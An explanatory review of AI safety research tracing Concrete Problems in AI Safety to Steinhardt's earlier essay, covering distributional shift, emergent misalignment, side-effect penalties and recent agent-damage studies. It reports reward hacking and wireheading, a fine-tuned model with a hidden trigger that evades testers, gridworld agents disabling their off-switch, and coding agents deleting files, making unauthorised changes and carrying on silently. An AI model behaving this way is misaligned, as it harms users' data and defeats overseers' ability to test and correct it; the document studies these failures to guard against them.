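Only the works by Sculley and by Ng and Russell contribute to the technical discussion. The essay also lists three short pieces by Christiano, and the paper lists his whole blog, so a generous count of shared sources is eight. The paper omits the essay's sources on fragile models and on transferring models between datasets, even though it has a long section on that subject.

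In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Wiblin (2017) asked Amodei why he had written the paper. Amodei answered that he and his co-authors had each thought a little about the problem and decided to write down all their ideas together. In a 2016 interview that Conn published, he had told Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that he found the existing technical work scattered across unconnected parts of the literature and wanted to review it in one place. Amodei named Bostrom and Yudkowsky for long-term concerns. He named Steinhardt as a collaborator but did not mention the essay.

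The authors also knew one another well. Amodei and Steinhardt had argued on the same side in a 2013 discussion with MIRI, and Christiano had commented on a draft of the essay. FLI's 2015 grant round supported Christiano's work on the paper. Karnofsky (2016) wrote that four of the six authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy, and that the paper showed what research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. These people probably exchanged ideas in conversation at least as much as in print. The essay is best seen as an early written version of a discussion that several of the authors were already having, and its influence on the paper is clearest in the parts about changing data and contracts.

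### Where the other problems came from

The terms "reward hacking" and "scalable oversight" do not occur in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. The essay's nearest idea is mis-optimization, which requires a powerful and highly capable AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* includes failures that do not require such capability, such as a weak robot breaking a vase. It also separates objectives that leave something out from objectives that a system can game, a distinction Steinhardt had not made in the essay.

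Amodei and colleagues credit other people for these ideas. On side effects, they cite Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, who asked for help with the mathematics of "reduced impact" in a 2012 post. He wanted to know how to make an AI achieve its goal while changing little else. The 2016 paper's penalties on change have the same aim.

Reward hacking has a longer history. Amodei and colleagues present it as a generalisation of *wireheading*, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter what it perceives. They argued that standard reinforcement-learning agents would use it to make their reward look high and would neglect the outside world. Amodei and colleagues wanted to test agents in more realistic versions of this, such as a simulated world whose physics would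 let an agent bend the light around its own camera. They also cite Daniel Dewey's 2014 paper on "reward engineering", a theoretical work on avoiding wireheading, and mention an evolved circuit that Bird and Layzell found working as a radio. The 2016 paper's contribution was to group these cases under one name, together with runaway advertising algorithms and Goodhart's law, and to propose experiments.

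Scalable oversight came largely from Christiano. A footnote says that the central part of the discussion draws heavily on an informal essay from his *AI Control* blog. The idea is *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. An ordinary agent receives its reward at every step, but this one sees it only occasionally, perhaps in a random tenth of its training episodes, although its final score depends on all of them. In another version, the agent chooses when to ask for the reward. The agent has to learn which easily observed signals predict the real reward. The cleaning robot might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection fairly well, and later that visible dirt predicts the answer. The authors thought this could also encourage honesty, because if the robot sweeps dirt under the rug, the user's cheerful reaction no longer predicts the inspection's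 result and the robot loses a useful signal.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the name "scalable supervision" for this problem in its abstract and "scalable oversight" in the section heading. Amodei was still using "scalable supervision" when he spoke to Wiblin a year later.

Christiano's idea also partly explains why the paper has no section on value learning, the first of the essay's research projects. Steinhardt had wanted algorithms that infer what people value, for instance from what they do. Under scalable oversight, people judge the system's work directly, so the system doesn't have to infer their values from behaviour that is often foolish or immoral. Steinhardt's other difficulty remains, because the people giving the judgments may be wrong about what they value. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats a long, careful human evaluation as close enough to the true objective and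 concentrates on how to manage with few such evaluations.

Safe exploration was already an established field, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls it arguably the most studied of its five problems. The paper gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and needs very little prior knowledge to see that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger. Yet common methods explore by choosing actions at random or by treating untried actions as promising. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to make an emergency climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but they could not list in advance every disaster that an agent running a power grid might cause. The closest thing in Steinhardt's essay is the worry that fast-changing capabilities will rule out trial and error by engineers, whereas safe exploration concerns trial and error by the machine.

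### Accidents instead of catastrophes

Steinhardt's case for extra precautions counted only harms to a large fraction of humanity, while Amodei and colleagues set no minimum scale of harm. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that invoking them can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) described most earlier discussion of AI safety as "very hypothetical and speculative", and called the five problems minor at present but important for future systems.

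This was partly intended to reach machine-learning researchers. Amodei told Wiblin that many of them thought AI safety was about machines malevolently attacking their creators, or feared that work on safety would encourage that idea. He was also unhappy with how the safety community framed its problems, because he could not see how to act on them. He therefore looked for problems with both a short-term and a long-term version. For distributional shift, the short-term version was Google's photo software labelling a black person as a gorilla. In the long-term version, an AI of human-level generality learns in a simulation, enters the real world and breaks things by accident. Researchers would work on the short-term version and update their methods as systems became more powerful.

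That is very close to what Steinhardt proposed to Muehlhauser in 2014, when he wanted to work through a series of progressively harder problems. It raises the same doubt about whether the methods will carry over. Amodei acknowledged that some dangers are almost certainly specific to powerful systems, but he doubted that anyone could identify them yet. Steinhardt had named a candidate in his essay, capabilities that change too fast for trial and error, but the paper has no project for it.

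Taylor et al. (2016), in a MIRI research agenda from the same year, set a stricter standard. They wanted methods that would still work for much more capable systems, and considered a method unsatisfactory in the long run if it relied on the system not discovering some fact. At least two of the remedies for reward hacking in Amodei et al. (2016) fail that standard. One would prevent an agent from learning how its reward is computed. The other is the trip wire, and Amodei and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable agent might see through it. They offered such measures as useful partial protection.

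The paper's distance from the extreme scenarios reflected a choice of emphasis more than a difference in belief. In the interview that Conn published, Amodei said that side effects or reward hacking in a system more powerful than humans would lead to some of the scenarios Bostrom describes. If he is right, the kind of failure that breaks a vase in the paper's example would, in a more capable robot, become the mis-optimization the essay describes.

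The approach won the paper a friendly reception from several sides. Amodei recalled that Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, had told the press that these were the right people asking the right questions. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper a milestone, and MIRI called it a very promising new agenda. The authors had also consulted more widely than Steinhardt. Like him, they thanked Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, but they also thanked Peter Norvig, Ilya Sutskever, Jeff Dean and other well-known AI researchers and engineers. The warm reception suggests that the paper reached the readers Steinhardt had wanted for the essay, though it is little evidence of whether the five problems were the right ones.

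### Raji and Dobbe's criticism

Almost all of the paper's examples are imaginary or come from laboratories and games. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with real cases, mostly from the 2010s, and found that the causes lay largely outside the original paper's categories.

Raji and Dobbe chose two fatal crashes as their examples for safe exploration. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida after its software failed to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Its software had not identified her as a pedestrian. In both cases the US National Transportation Safety Board looked beyond the software. It blamed an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber, whose managers could review how their test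 drivers behaved but rarely did. The Uber driver had been looking at a phone. The Tesla driver could have taken control at any time but relied too heavily on the automation, and the car did not monitor his attention effectively. Raji and Dobbe conclude that the safety features existed but people failed to use them.

Amodei and colleagues worry that human overseers are scarce, slow and expensive, but they miss the possibility that an overseer may be bored, badly trained or poorly managed. The crashes are less convincing as examples of unsafe exploration. In the paper, this means that a learning agent tries an action that looks worse than the alternatives in order to find out more, and neither car is known to have done that. Both failed to identify what was in front of them and drove on. This resembles the silent errors in the paper's section on distributional change, one of the two problems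 that Raji and Dobbe did not test. An accident can also have several causes. A car that detected its own uncertainty and slowed down might have spared the pedestrian even with a distracted driver, though a company that neglects its drivers might also neglect such a feature.

Raji and Dobbe object that companies often know about harmful side effects and accept them. Netflix released customer data for a contest to improve its recommendations and then faced a lawsuit over privacy. Facial recognition requires millions of images of faces, poorly paid workers label disturbing material, and training large models uses a lot of energy. Better reward functions would not prevent any of this if the people in charge prefer the benefits.

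Amodei and colleagues could answer that these are not accidents by their definition, and that they listed privacy, fairness and policy as separate problems that deserve work. That is a fair defence of the paper as a research agenda, but a less adequate one if people treat the five problems as an account of AI safety as a whole, as the title encourages. They say that the real aim in avoiding side effects is to avoid harming others, but their proposed solutions assume a designer who shares that aim.

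The medical case is the weakest of the three. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million over five years in an advisory system based on IBM's Watson. The system lacked access to patient records, so it learned from guidelines and published studies, which is a good example of a more easily obtained substitute for the real objective. Raji and Dobbe add that it could not adapt when a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer based on trials with 55 patients, only four of whom had the disease. They say the project closed as a result, and that no doctor had trusted the system with actual patients. But they date the drug's discovery to 2018 and cite a 2017 article for the closure, so the drug cannot have caused it. And if no doctor used the system on patients, the failure was expensive but was not a harmful accident.

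Raji and Dobbe conclude from their cases that researchers should study mistakes in engineering practice as well as in theory, derive their safety problems from real failures, and give the people whom a system affects a say in what counts as safe. The second recommendation is hard to apply to systems that do not exist yet, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is partly about such systems. The recommendation is sound for systems already in use, and the two crash investigations found much that a thought experiment about a robot would miss.

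Steinhardt's essay is in some ways closer to these critics' views than the paper is. He counts unemployment and deliberate attacks among the risks and wants economists and policy experts to help study them. But the critics' strongest evidence, the two car crashes, would not have met his threshold for extra precautions.

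## Models that fail when the data change

Two of the four defects listed in Steinhardt's *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, fragility and poor understanding, concern new data. His evidence for fragility was a classifier whose accuracy fell from 92 to 58 per cent on a "superficially similar" dataset. He took these figures from a paper by Hal Daumé III and Daniel Marcu on named-entity classifiers, which sort the people, places and organisations mentioned in a text into types.

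Steinhardt misread the paper. The figures of 92.1 and 57.6 per cent in Daumé and Marcu's *Domain Adaptation for Statistical Classifiers* (2006) are two models' scores on the same test data, transcripts of personal conversations, so neither is an accuracy on news. The model that scored 57.6 per cent had learned from about 23,000 labelled examples from the news and none from conversations. The model that scored 92.1 per cent had the same news examples plus 1,000 from conversations, and combined them with a method that Daumé and Marcu had devised. The gap between the scores shows how much adaptation helped.

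Steinhardt's broader point still holds after the correction. A rule that always answers "person" would have scored 77.8 per cent on the conversations, because speakers keep saying "I" and "you". The classifier trained on 23,000 news examples scored 20 points lower. But edited news and rambling talk are hardly similar, even superficially, and a change in the data does not always reduce accuracy. On another task in the same paper, restoring capital letters in broadcast transcripts, a model trained on the *Wall Street Journal* scored 94.6 per cent, against 94.7 for one trained on broadcast text.

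There is better evidence that models can perform unevenly even on data that looks similar. Agarwal and Nenkova (2023), in *Named Entity Recognition in a Very Homogeneous Domain*, took all their sentences from one English-language newspaper and found that performance still varied significantly between news topics.

Daumé and Marcu's method assumes that some examples are common to both sources and others are specific to one. "The" is a determiner everywhere, but "monitor" is almost always a verb in the *Wall Street Journal* and usually a noun in technical manuals. For each new example, the method estimates how likely it is to be specific to conversation, and weights a general classifier and a conversational one accordingly. The estimate was 2 per cent for a mention of New Jersey and 98 per cent for "kid". With only 1,000 labelled conversation examples, the error rate fell from 42 to 8 per cent.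 Engineers often have no labels at all from the new setting, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" took up that harder case in 2016.

### Correcting for a shift without new labels

The reweighting that Amodei and colleagues described, with weights $w(x)=p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, assumes *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but the right answer to any given input does not. If $\ell(x)$ is the postcode reader's average loss on image $x$, the weighted loss at home (under $p_0$) has the same expected value as the plain loss abroad (under $p^*$):

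$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[w(x)\,\ell(x)]=\int p_0(x)\,\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\,\ell(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\ell(x)]$$

The estimate is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off. As a rule of thumb, $n$ weighted examples are worth about $n/\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[w^2]$ labelled examples from abroad, where

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[w(x)^2]=\int \frac{p^*(x)^2}{p_0(x)}\,dx$$

The training distribution is in the denominator, so inputs that are rare at home and common abroad dominate the result. Barred sevens make up 1 per cent of all sevens at home and half of them abroad, so the expression comes to $0.5^2/0.01+0.5^2/0.99\approx 25.3$, and 1,000 labelled sevens have an effective sample size of about 40.

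Real images differ in many small ways at once, and the factors multiply. Suppose a pixel is dark in 50 per cent of images at home and 60 per cent abroad. That pixel alone contributes a harmless factor of 1.04. But if such pixels vary independently, a hundred of them give $1.04^{100}\approx 50$, and the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image give about $2\times10^{13}$. No training set is big enough to make up for that. Even a single measurement can make the variance of the weights infinite. If the slant of handwriting follows a bell curve in both countries, this happens when the variance of the slant abroad is at least twice that at home.

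Amodei and colleagues also looked to *partially specified models*, which make assumptions about one aspect of the data and leave the rest open. In their example, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise that averages zero whatever the inputs are. Suppose taxi fares are two euros a kilometre plus such noise. Short city trips are then enough to estimate the rate, and the same rate gives the best predictions for long country trips, however the noise is distributed. But if the meter switches to a lower rate after 20 kilometres, the assumption is false, and data from short trips would not show this. Most of these tools came from econometrics, and Amodei and colleagues did not know whether they would scale to complex problems.

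### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Engineers who cannot correct for a shift may still be able to find out how badly a model is doing. The formula for comparing three programs follows from a short calculation. Suppose programs $i$ and $j$ are right with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, the same for sevens as for other digits, and err independently given the true answer. Then their rate of agreement minus their rate of disagreement is

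$$c_{ij}=p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j)-p_i(1-p_j)-(1-p_i)p_j=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$$

Now let programs 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of images, 1 and 3 on 70 per cent, and 2 and 3 on 65 per cent. That makes $c_{12}=0.48$, $c_{13}=0.40$ and $c_{23}=0.30$. Writing $a_i$ for $2p_i-1$,

$$a_1=\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times0.40}{0.30}}=0.8,\qquad a_2=\frac{0.48}{0.8}=0.6,\qquad a_3=\frac{0.40}{0.8}=0.5$$

The accuracies are therefore 90, 80 and 75 per cent, calculated without labelling any images. Accuracies of 10, 20 and 25 per cent would produce the same agreement, so the engineers also have to know that the programs are right more than half the time.

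Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. Suppose a tenth of the images are of an unusual kind that all three programs get wrong, and the rest are as before. The true accuracies fall to 81, 72 and 67.5 per cent. But the programs agree with one another on every unusual image, so their pairwise agreement rises to 76.6, 73 and 68.5 per cent, and the formula's estimates of their accuracy rise to about 90.7, 82.7 and 78.3 per cent. In the extreme case, three copies of one program agree on everything, and the formula gives each an accuracy of 100 per cent.

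*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) extended the idea from right-or-wrong votes to graded losses, many classes and sequences. Its method needs only one model, but the model's input must split into three parts, or "views", that are independent given the label, and the model must add up a score from each. From unlabelled data, the algorithm computes the average scores of each view and the average products of scores from two and three views. It then solves for how strongly each view favours each class, for each possible true class. The number of unlabelled examples it needs grows with the number of classes but not with the number of parameters in the model. The guarantee holds however different the new data are from the training data, as long as the views are independent given the label.

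To test this, Steinhardt and Liang built images guaranteed to meet the assumption. They drew three handwritten versions of the same digit at random and took every third pixel from each. After training a model on 10,000 such images, they changed the brightness of the test images by increasing amounts, and the algorithm estimated the error accurately throughout. They also used the unlabelled images to retrain the model. Retraining was worse than leaving the model alone for small changes in brightness, but far better for large ones.

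This is good evidence that the mathematics works, but weak evidence about ordinary photographs, where the parts of an image usually depend on one another. Steinhardt and Liang called the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework and offered a partial remedy. If people write a 4 in several ways, the views only need to be independent among 4s written the same way, but someone then has to supply additional scores that tell the ways apart. They left open whether anyone could estimate the error when the views are not completely independent.

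### Benchmarks and larger training sets

Over the following years, researchers built many datasets to measure how much accuracy models lose when the data change. Several were variants of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Dan Hendrycks and collaborators made versions with blur, noise and snow (ImageNet-C), with paintings, cartoons and other renditions (ImageNet-R), and with natural photographs chosen because a standard network had misclassified them (ImageNet-A). Steinhardt co-wrote the papers that introduced ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

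*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa, Liang and colleagues, 2021) is a set of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. In one, a model has to recognise animals photographed by automatic cameras in places that weren't in its training data. In another, it looks for tumours in tissue slides from a hospital it wasn't trained on. Models did substantially worse on the unfamiliar data, and training methods designed for such shifts did not close the gap.

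In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. With suitably scaled axes, the points for very different models often fell close to one straight line. The same pattern appeared many times in a larger comparison of more than 100,000 models across 60 shifts in vision and language. It means that a model that is more accurate on familiar data will usually be more accurate on shifted data as well. But it also means that changing the architecture or training procedure mostly moves a model along the line, and its loss of accuracy under the shift remains about what its accuracy on familiar data would predict. The pattern has exceptions, and was much weaker for the tumour slides in WILDS, where mistakes are particularly harmful.

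Finding the line takes labels from the new setting, which brings back the 2016 problem. Baek and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that when accuracies fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree fall on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so engineers can draw the agreement line and use it to predict accuracy. Like Steinhardt and Liang's method, this infers accuracy from agreement, but it relies on an observed regularity rather than independence. Either may fail to hold for the next shift.

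Garg and colleagues (2022) instead used the model's confidence to predict its accuracy on new data. Suppose the postcode reader is right on 95 per cent of images at home. The engineers find the confidence level that 95 per cent of those images exceed, then measure what share of images from abroad exceed it. If 80 per cent do, they predict 80 per cent accuracy. This worked well on many benchmarks, but it overestimates accuracy when the model is confidently wrong abroad, and those silent errors most worried Amodei and colleagues.

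The largest improvement came from training on far more varied data. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. Without training on ImageNet's labelled examples, it matched a standard network's 76.2 per cent accuracy on the ordinary test set. On ImageNet-R it scored 88.9 per cent, against 37.7 for the standard network. Fang and colleagues (2022) compared possible explanations and concluded that the diversity of CLIP's training data was the main cause. Part of this success comes from making fewer images unfamiliar, since little in ImageNet-R is new to a model that has already trained on many cartoons.

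Results were similar for tagging named entities, the task in Steinhardt's example. Taggers that start from large language models pretrained on recent text lose much less accuracy on recent news than older taggers do, even when both learn from labelled examples in an old newswire collection. But taggers trained mostly on American or British text still lost more than ten points in some cases on English-language news from around the world, with the largest losses for Africa and Oceania. Adding worldwide examples to the training data removed most of the loss, much as adding 1,000 conversation examples had for Daumé and Marcu.

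Training a pretrained model on a narrow task can undo some of the robustness it gained from pretraining. Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained image model to a task. Adjusting all of its parameters made it about 2 percentage points more accurate on familiar data than adjusting only the last layer, but about 7 points less accurate on shifted data. Developers who tested only on familiar data would have picked the less robust model.

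### Easy questions and consistent answers

It is hard to tell what counts as a shift for a large language model, because its training data cover much of the internet and developers seldom publish them. One alternative is to change a question slightly and see whether the model still answers correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one, the model must look at a picture and count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four, with a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

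Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and all five scored 100 per cent on a measure that gives credit for succeeding at least once. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants, they averaged 85.8 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4 per cent. Across all 18 models, scores for consistent success were 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points lower than scores for succeeding at least once. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text and symbols.

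Some of that gap would appear even if all four questions were identical. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 88.5 per cent of the time. The combined score does not separate this inconsistency from sensitivity to the changes between variants. Like ImageNet-A, the test also exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. It is still good evidence for Steinhardt's complaint that models are poorly understood, because someone who has seen a leading model answer one of these questions correctly cannot safely assume that it will answer the next variant correctly too.

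Consistency matters even more for agents because they act over many steps. If each step succeeds 97 per cent of the time and the agent never recovers from a mistake, it completes a 20-step task only 54 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues left agents out so that their results would reflect the models alone, not their tools. Their measure builds on one that Yao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *τ-bench*, a test in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half the tasks. It succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks. Agents have improved greatly since then, but an average success rate still does not show this kind of inconsistency.

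### Narrow training with broad effects

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) reported a failure that neither Steinhardt nor Amodei and colleagues had described. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplies code with a security hole and doesn't mention it. They then asked the model about subjects unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

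As a control, Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but had the user request it for a computer-security class. The broad misalignment did not appear, so bad code alone was not enough to cause it, and the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. It then gave misaligned answers mainly when the question contained the trigger, so a tester who did not know the phrase could easily have passed the model as safe.

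Other groups soon extended the finding. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect by training models as small as half a billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. They also reported that experts surveyed before the original publication found the result highly unexpected. Researchers at OpenAI identified patterns of internal activity that controlled the behaviour, and showed that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed it. Developers must notice the problem before they can apply this repair.

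Emergent misalignment is a different kind of generalisation failure from the one Daumé and Marcu studied. Their news-trained classifier performed badly on conversations, whereas the fine-tuned GPT-4o stayed fluent and capable but gave harmful answers. Steinhardt had treated changing data as an ordinary engineering problem and the acquisition of values as a reason for extraordinary precautions. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, a small change in the training data altered what looks like the model's values in situations the new data did not cover. Their model only imitated examples, but a similar result can occur when a model learns to game its reward during training.

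Distributional shift became a research program, with shared benchmarks, competing methods and groups that still work on it. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the test came with a three-week public contest and $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still get wrong. Much of the practical work on making models robust now consists of collecting larger and more varied training sets. Steinhardt and Liang's three-view method stalled in its original form, although the agreement methods of the 2020s address the same question. Amodei and colleagues had hoped for a single method that could consistently estimate a model's performance on new data across many tasks. No method can do this for every possible shift, because unlabelled data alone cannot show whether the right answers have changed.

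## Goals that are too narrow or can be gamed

Steinhardt gave mis-optimization only two sentences in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. He described a highly capable AI that gains a great deal of power, pursues "an overly narrow goal" and ends up harming "humans or human value". He conceded that this may sound implausible, but argued that it is easier to improve an AI's capabilities than its values.

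His description covers two faults in a goal. The goal may leave out things people care about, so that the AI damages them while pursuing it, as when the cleaning robot in the 2016 paper breaks a vase. Or the AI may be able to score highly without doing what its designers wanted, as when the robot covers up a mess instead of cleaning it. Neither fault requires a highly capable AI, so researchers could study both in small simulations. After 2016 they mostly studied the two separately, as "side effects" and "reward hacking".

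### Penalties for side effects

A penalty for side effects measures change against a point of comparison, which researchers call the *baseline*. Amodei and colleagues suggested using a world in which the robot had stayed passive, but that baseline can lead a robot to undo its own work. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the robot, the vase would have fallen off the end and broken, so an intact vase counts as a change and the penalty applies at every step. The robot's best plan is to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

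Turner and colleagues instead compared each action with doing nothing in the current state. Once the vase is off the belt, the agent incurs no penalty for leaving it alone.

They also changed what the penalty measures. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, measures how much an action alters the agent's ability to achieve other goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$, which can be random. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could expect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on did its best for $R_i$. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

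$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task itself and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty weighs.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and an idle robot could expect rewards of 10, 8 and 6 from them. Taking a short cut through the vase would change these to 7, 8 and 5. The changes add up to 4, a sixth of the original total of 24. Multiplying that sixth by $\lambda=0.67$, the default in the experiments, gives a penalty of about 0.11, and the robot goes round the vase unless the time saved is worth more than that. The designer doesn't have to mention vases. Breaking things tends to reduce what an agent can do for many different goals, so random goals can stand in for the ones the designer forgot. In one of the experiments, five random goals were enough.

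The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that is about to be shut down can achieve nothing afterwards, so disabling the switch increases its ability to achieve almost any goal. A penalty for losses alone would not count that increase.

Turner and colleagues tried several versions in five gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares, each with one side effect that the agent should avoid. They also tested *relative reachability*, an earlier method by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues that penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach.

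| Agent | Jams a crate in a corner | Bumps into a person | Disables the off-switch | Puts the vase back | Blocks a moving pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Relative reachability | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, full version | No | No | No | No | No |
| Same, compared with the starting state | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same, compared with never having acted | No | No | No | Yes | No |
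| Same, counting only losses | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Same, learned without a model of the world | No | No | Yes | No | No |

These results are better evidence about baselines than about attainable utility, because Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains.

The failure in the last row comes from looking only one step ahead. For example, an auxiliary goal might give a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays switched on, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma=0.996$. Staying on forever is worth $1/(1-0.996)=250$. If the agent idles for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so idling is worth $0.996\times 250=249$. Disabling the switch now therefore incurs a penalty of 1, although the difference between staying on and shutting down is 250. The full version corrects this by simulating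 several steps of inaction, but this requires an accurate model of the agent's surroundings, and in the experiments it had a perfect one.

Gridworlds have a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Wainwright and Eckersley, introduced a much harder test and called side effects a "large and unsolved problem". SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. An agent earns points by building or removing patterns. The side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs green cells unrelated to its task.

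In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli needed only one auxiliary goal, which a small network derived from random exploration. On the easiest building task, their agent caused 28 per cent as many side effects as an agent trained without a penalty. When random new cells kept appearing, it caused 39 per cent as many and earned 11 per cent more reward. It did less well on the other two tasks. On one with more green cells, it caused 63 per cent as many side effects and earned less reward, and on a removal task it caused about three-quarters as many.

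A simple penalty for any change from the starting state protected the green cells better on those two tasks, but the agent earned less reward. Where new cells kept appearing, an agent with that penalty usually earned no reward. This supports the argument about baselines, because comparing with a past state works only if the world doesn't change on its own. But Turner and colleagues tested their agents on the training levels, so the results are weak evidence of how the agents would do on new ones. They also found that the agent stopped moving when they raised $\lambda$ far enough.

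### Agents that damage files and records

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) used the gridworld and SafeLife work in a broader argument about agents that gain too much control. Overman and Bayati (2026) later applied the penalty to language models in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They kept its form but replaced the $Q_i$, which are hard to compute, with scores from several overseers, and adjusted $\lambda$ automatically after each success or failure.

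Most recent work on side effects has a more practical origin. Companies now sell language-model agents that can edit files, send email and run commands, and some of these agents destroy things. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 207 of them, someone had suffered harm or demonstrated an attack. Where the reports gave enough detail, 44 per cent of these cases involved bad writes, 39 per cent deletions and 17 per cent leaked secrets. The loss was at least partly permanent in 40 per cent, and in 68 per cent the agent carried on as though nothing had happened.

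These figures do not show how often agents cause damage, because people post about disasters and not about uneventful sessions. The causes also vary. One agent deleted an entire project after its user asked it to delete only the files it had created, which fits the idea of an agent pursuing a goal without regard for anything else. Another made a typing error that a better objective would not have prevented. It tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory.

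For rates, a controlled test is better. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of permitted changes, $A$. If $W$ is the set of changes that the agent actually makes, the collateral damage is whatever lies outside the list:

$$\text{CD}=W\setminus A$$

An agent that moves one meeting as requested and also cancels the rest of the series has completed the task and caused collateral damage.

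Eleven leading models from early 2026 made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 12.8 per cent among runs that met the goal, but that figure includes ambiguous requests, such as one to forward an email when two messages fit the description. The only safe response to those requests was to ask, so the test set no goal that the agent could fail to meet. Without them, 4.1 per cent of successful runs caused collateral damage, which is the fairer estimate of how often an agent completes a task but also makes unauthorised changes. Across all runs, the rate ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the models completed similar shares of the tasks.

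SABENCH avoids the baseline problem by having people list what each task permits. Attainable utility preservation was an attempt to make such lists unnecessary. Lists are practical for a test with 201 tasks, but nobody can write one for everything an agent might do in a real office. SABENCH also counts all unauthorised changes equally, whether a stray comment on a ticket or a message to the wrong customer.

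*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) says that researchers have mostly considered the side effects of language-model agents when testing them, and less often when training them. The paper's experiments trained agents on examples of actions to avoid, but none of the agents learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant.

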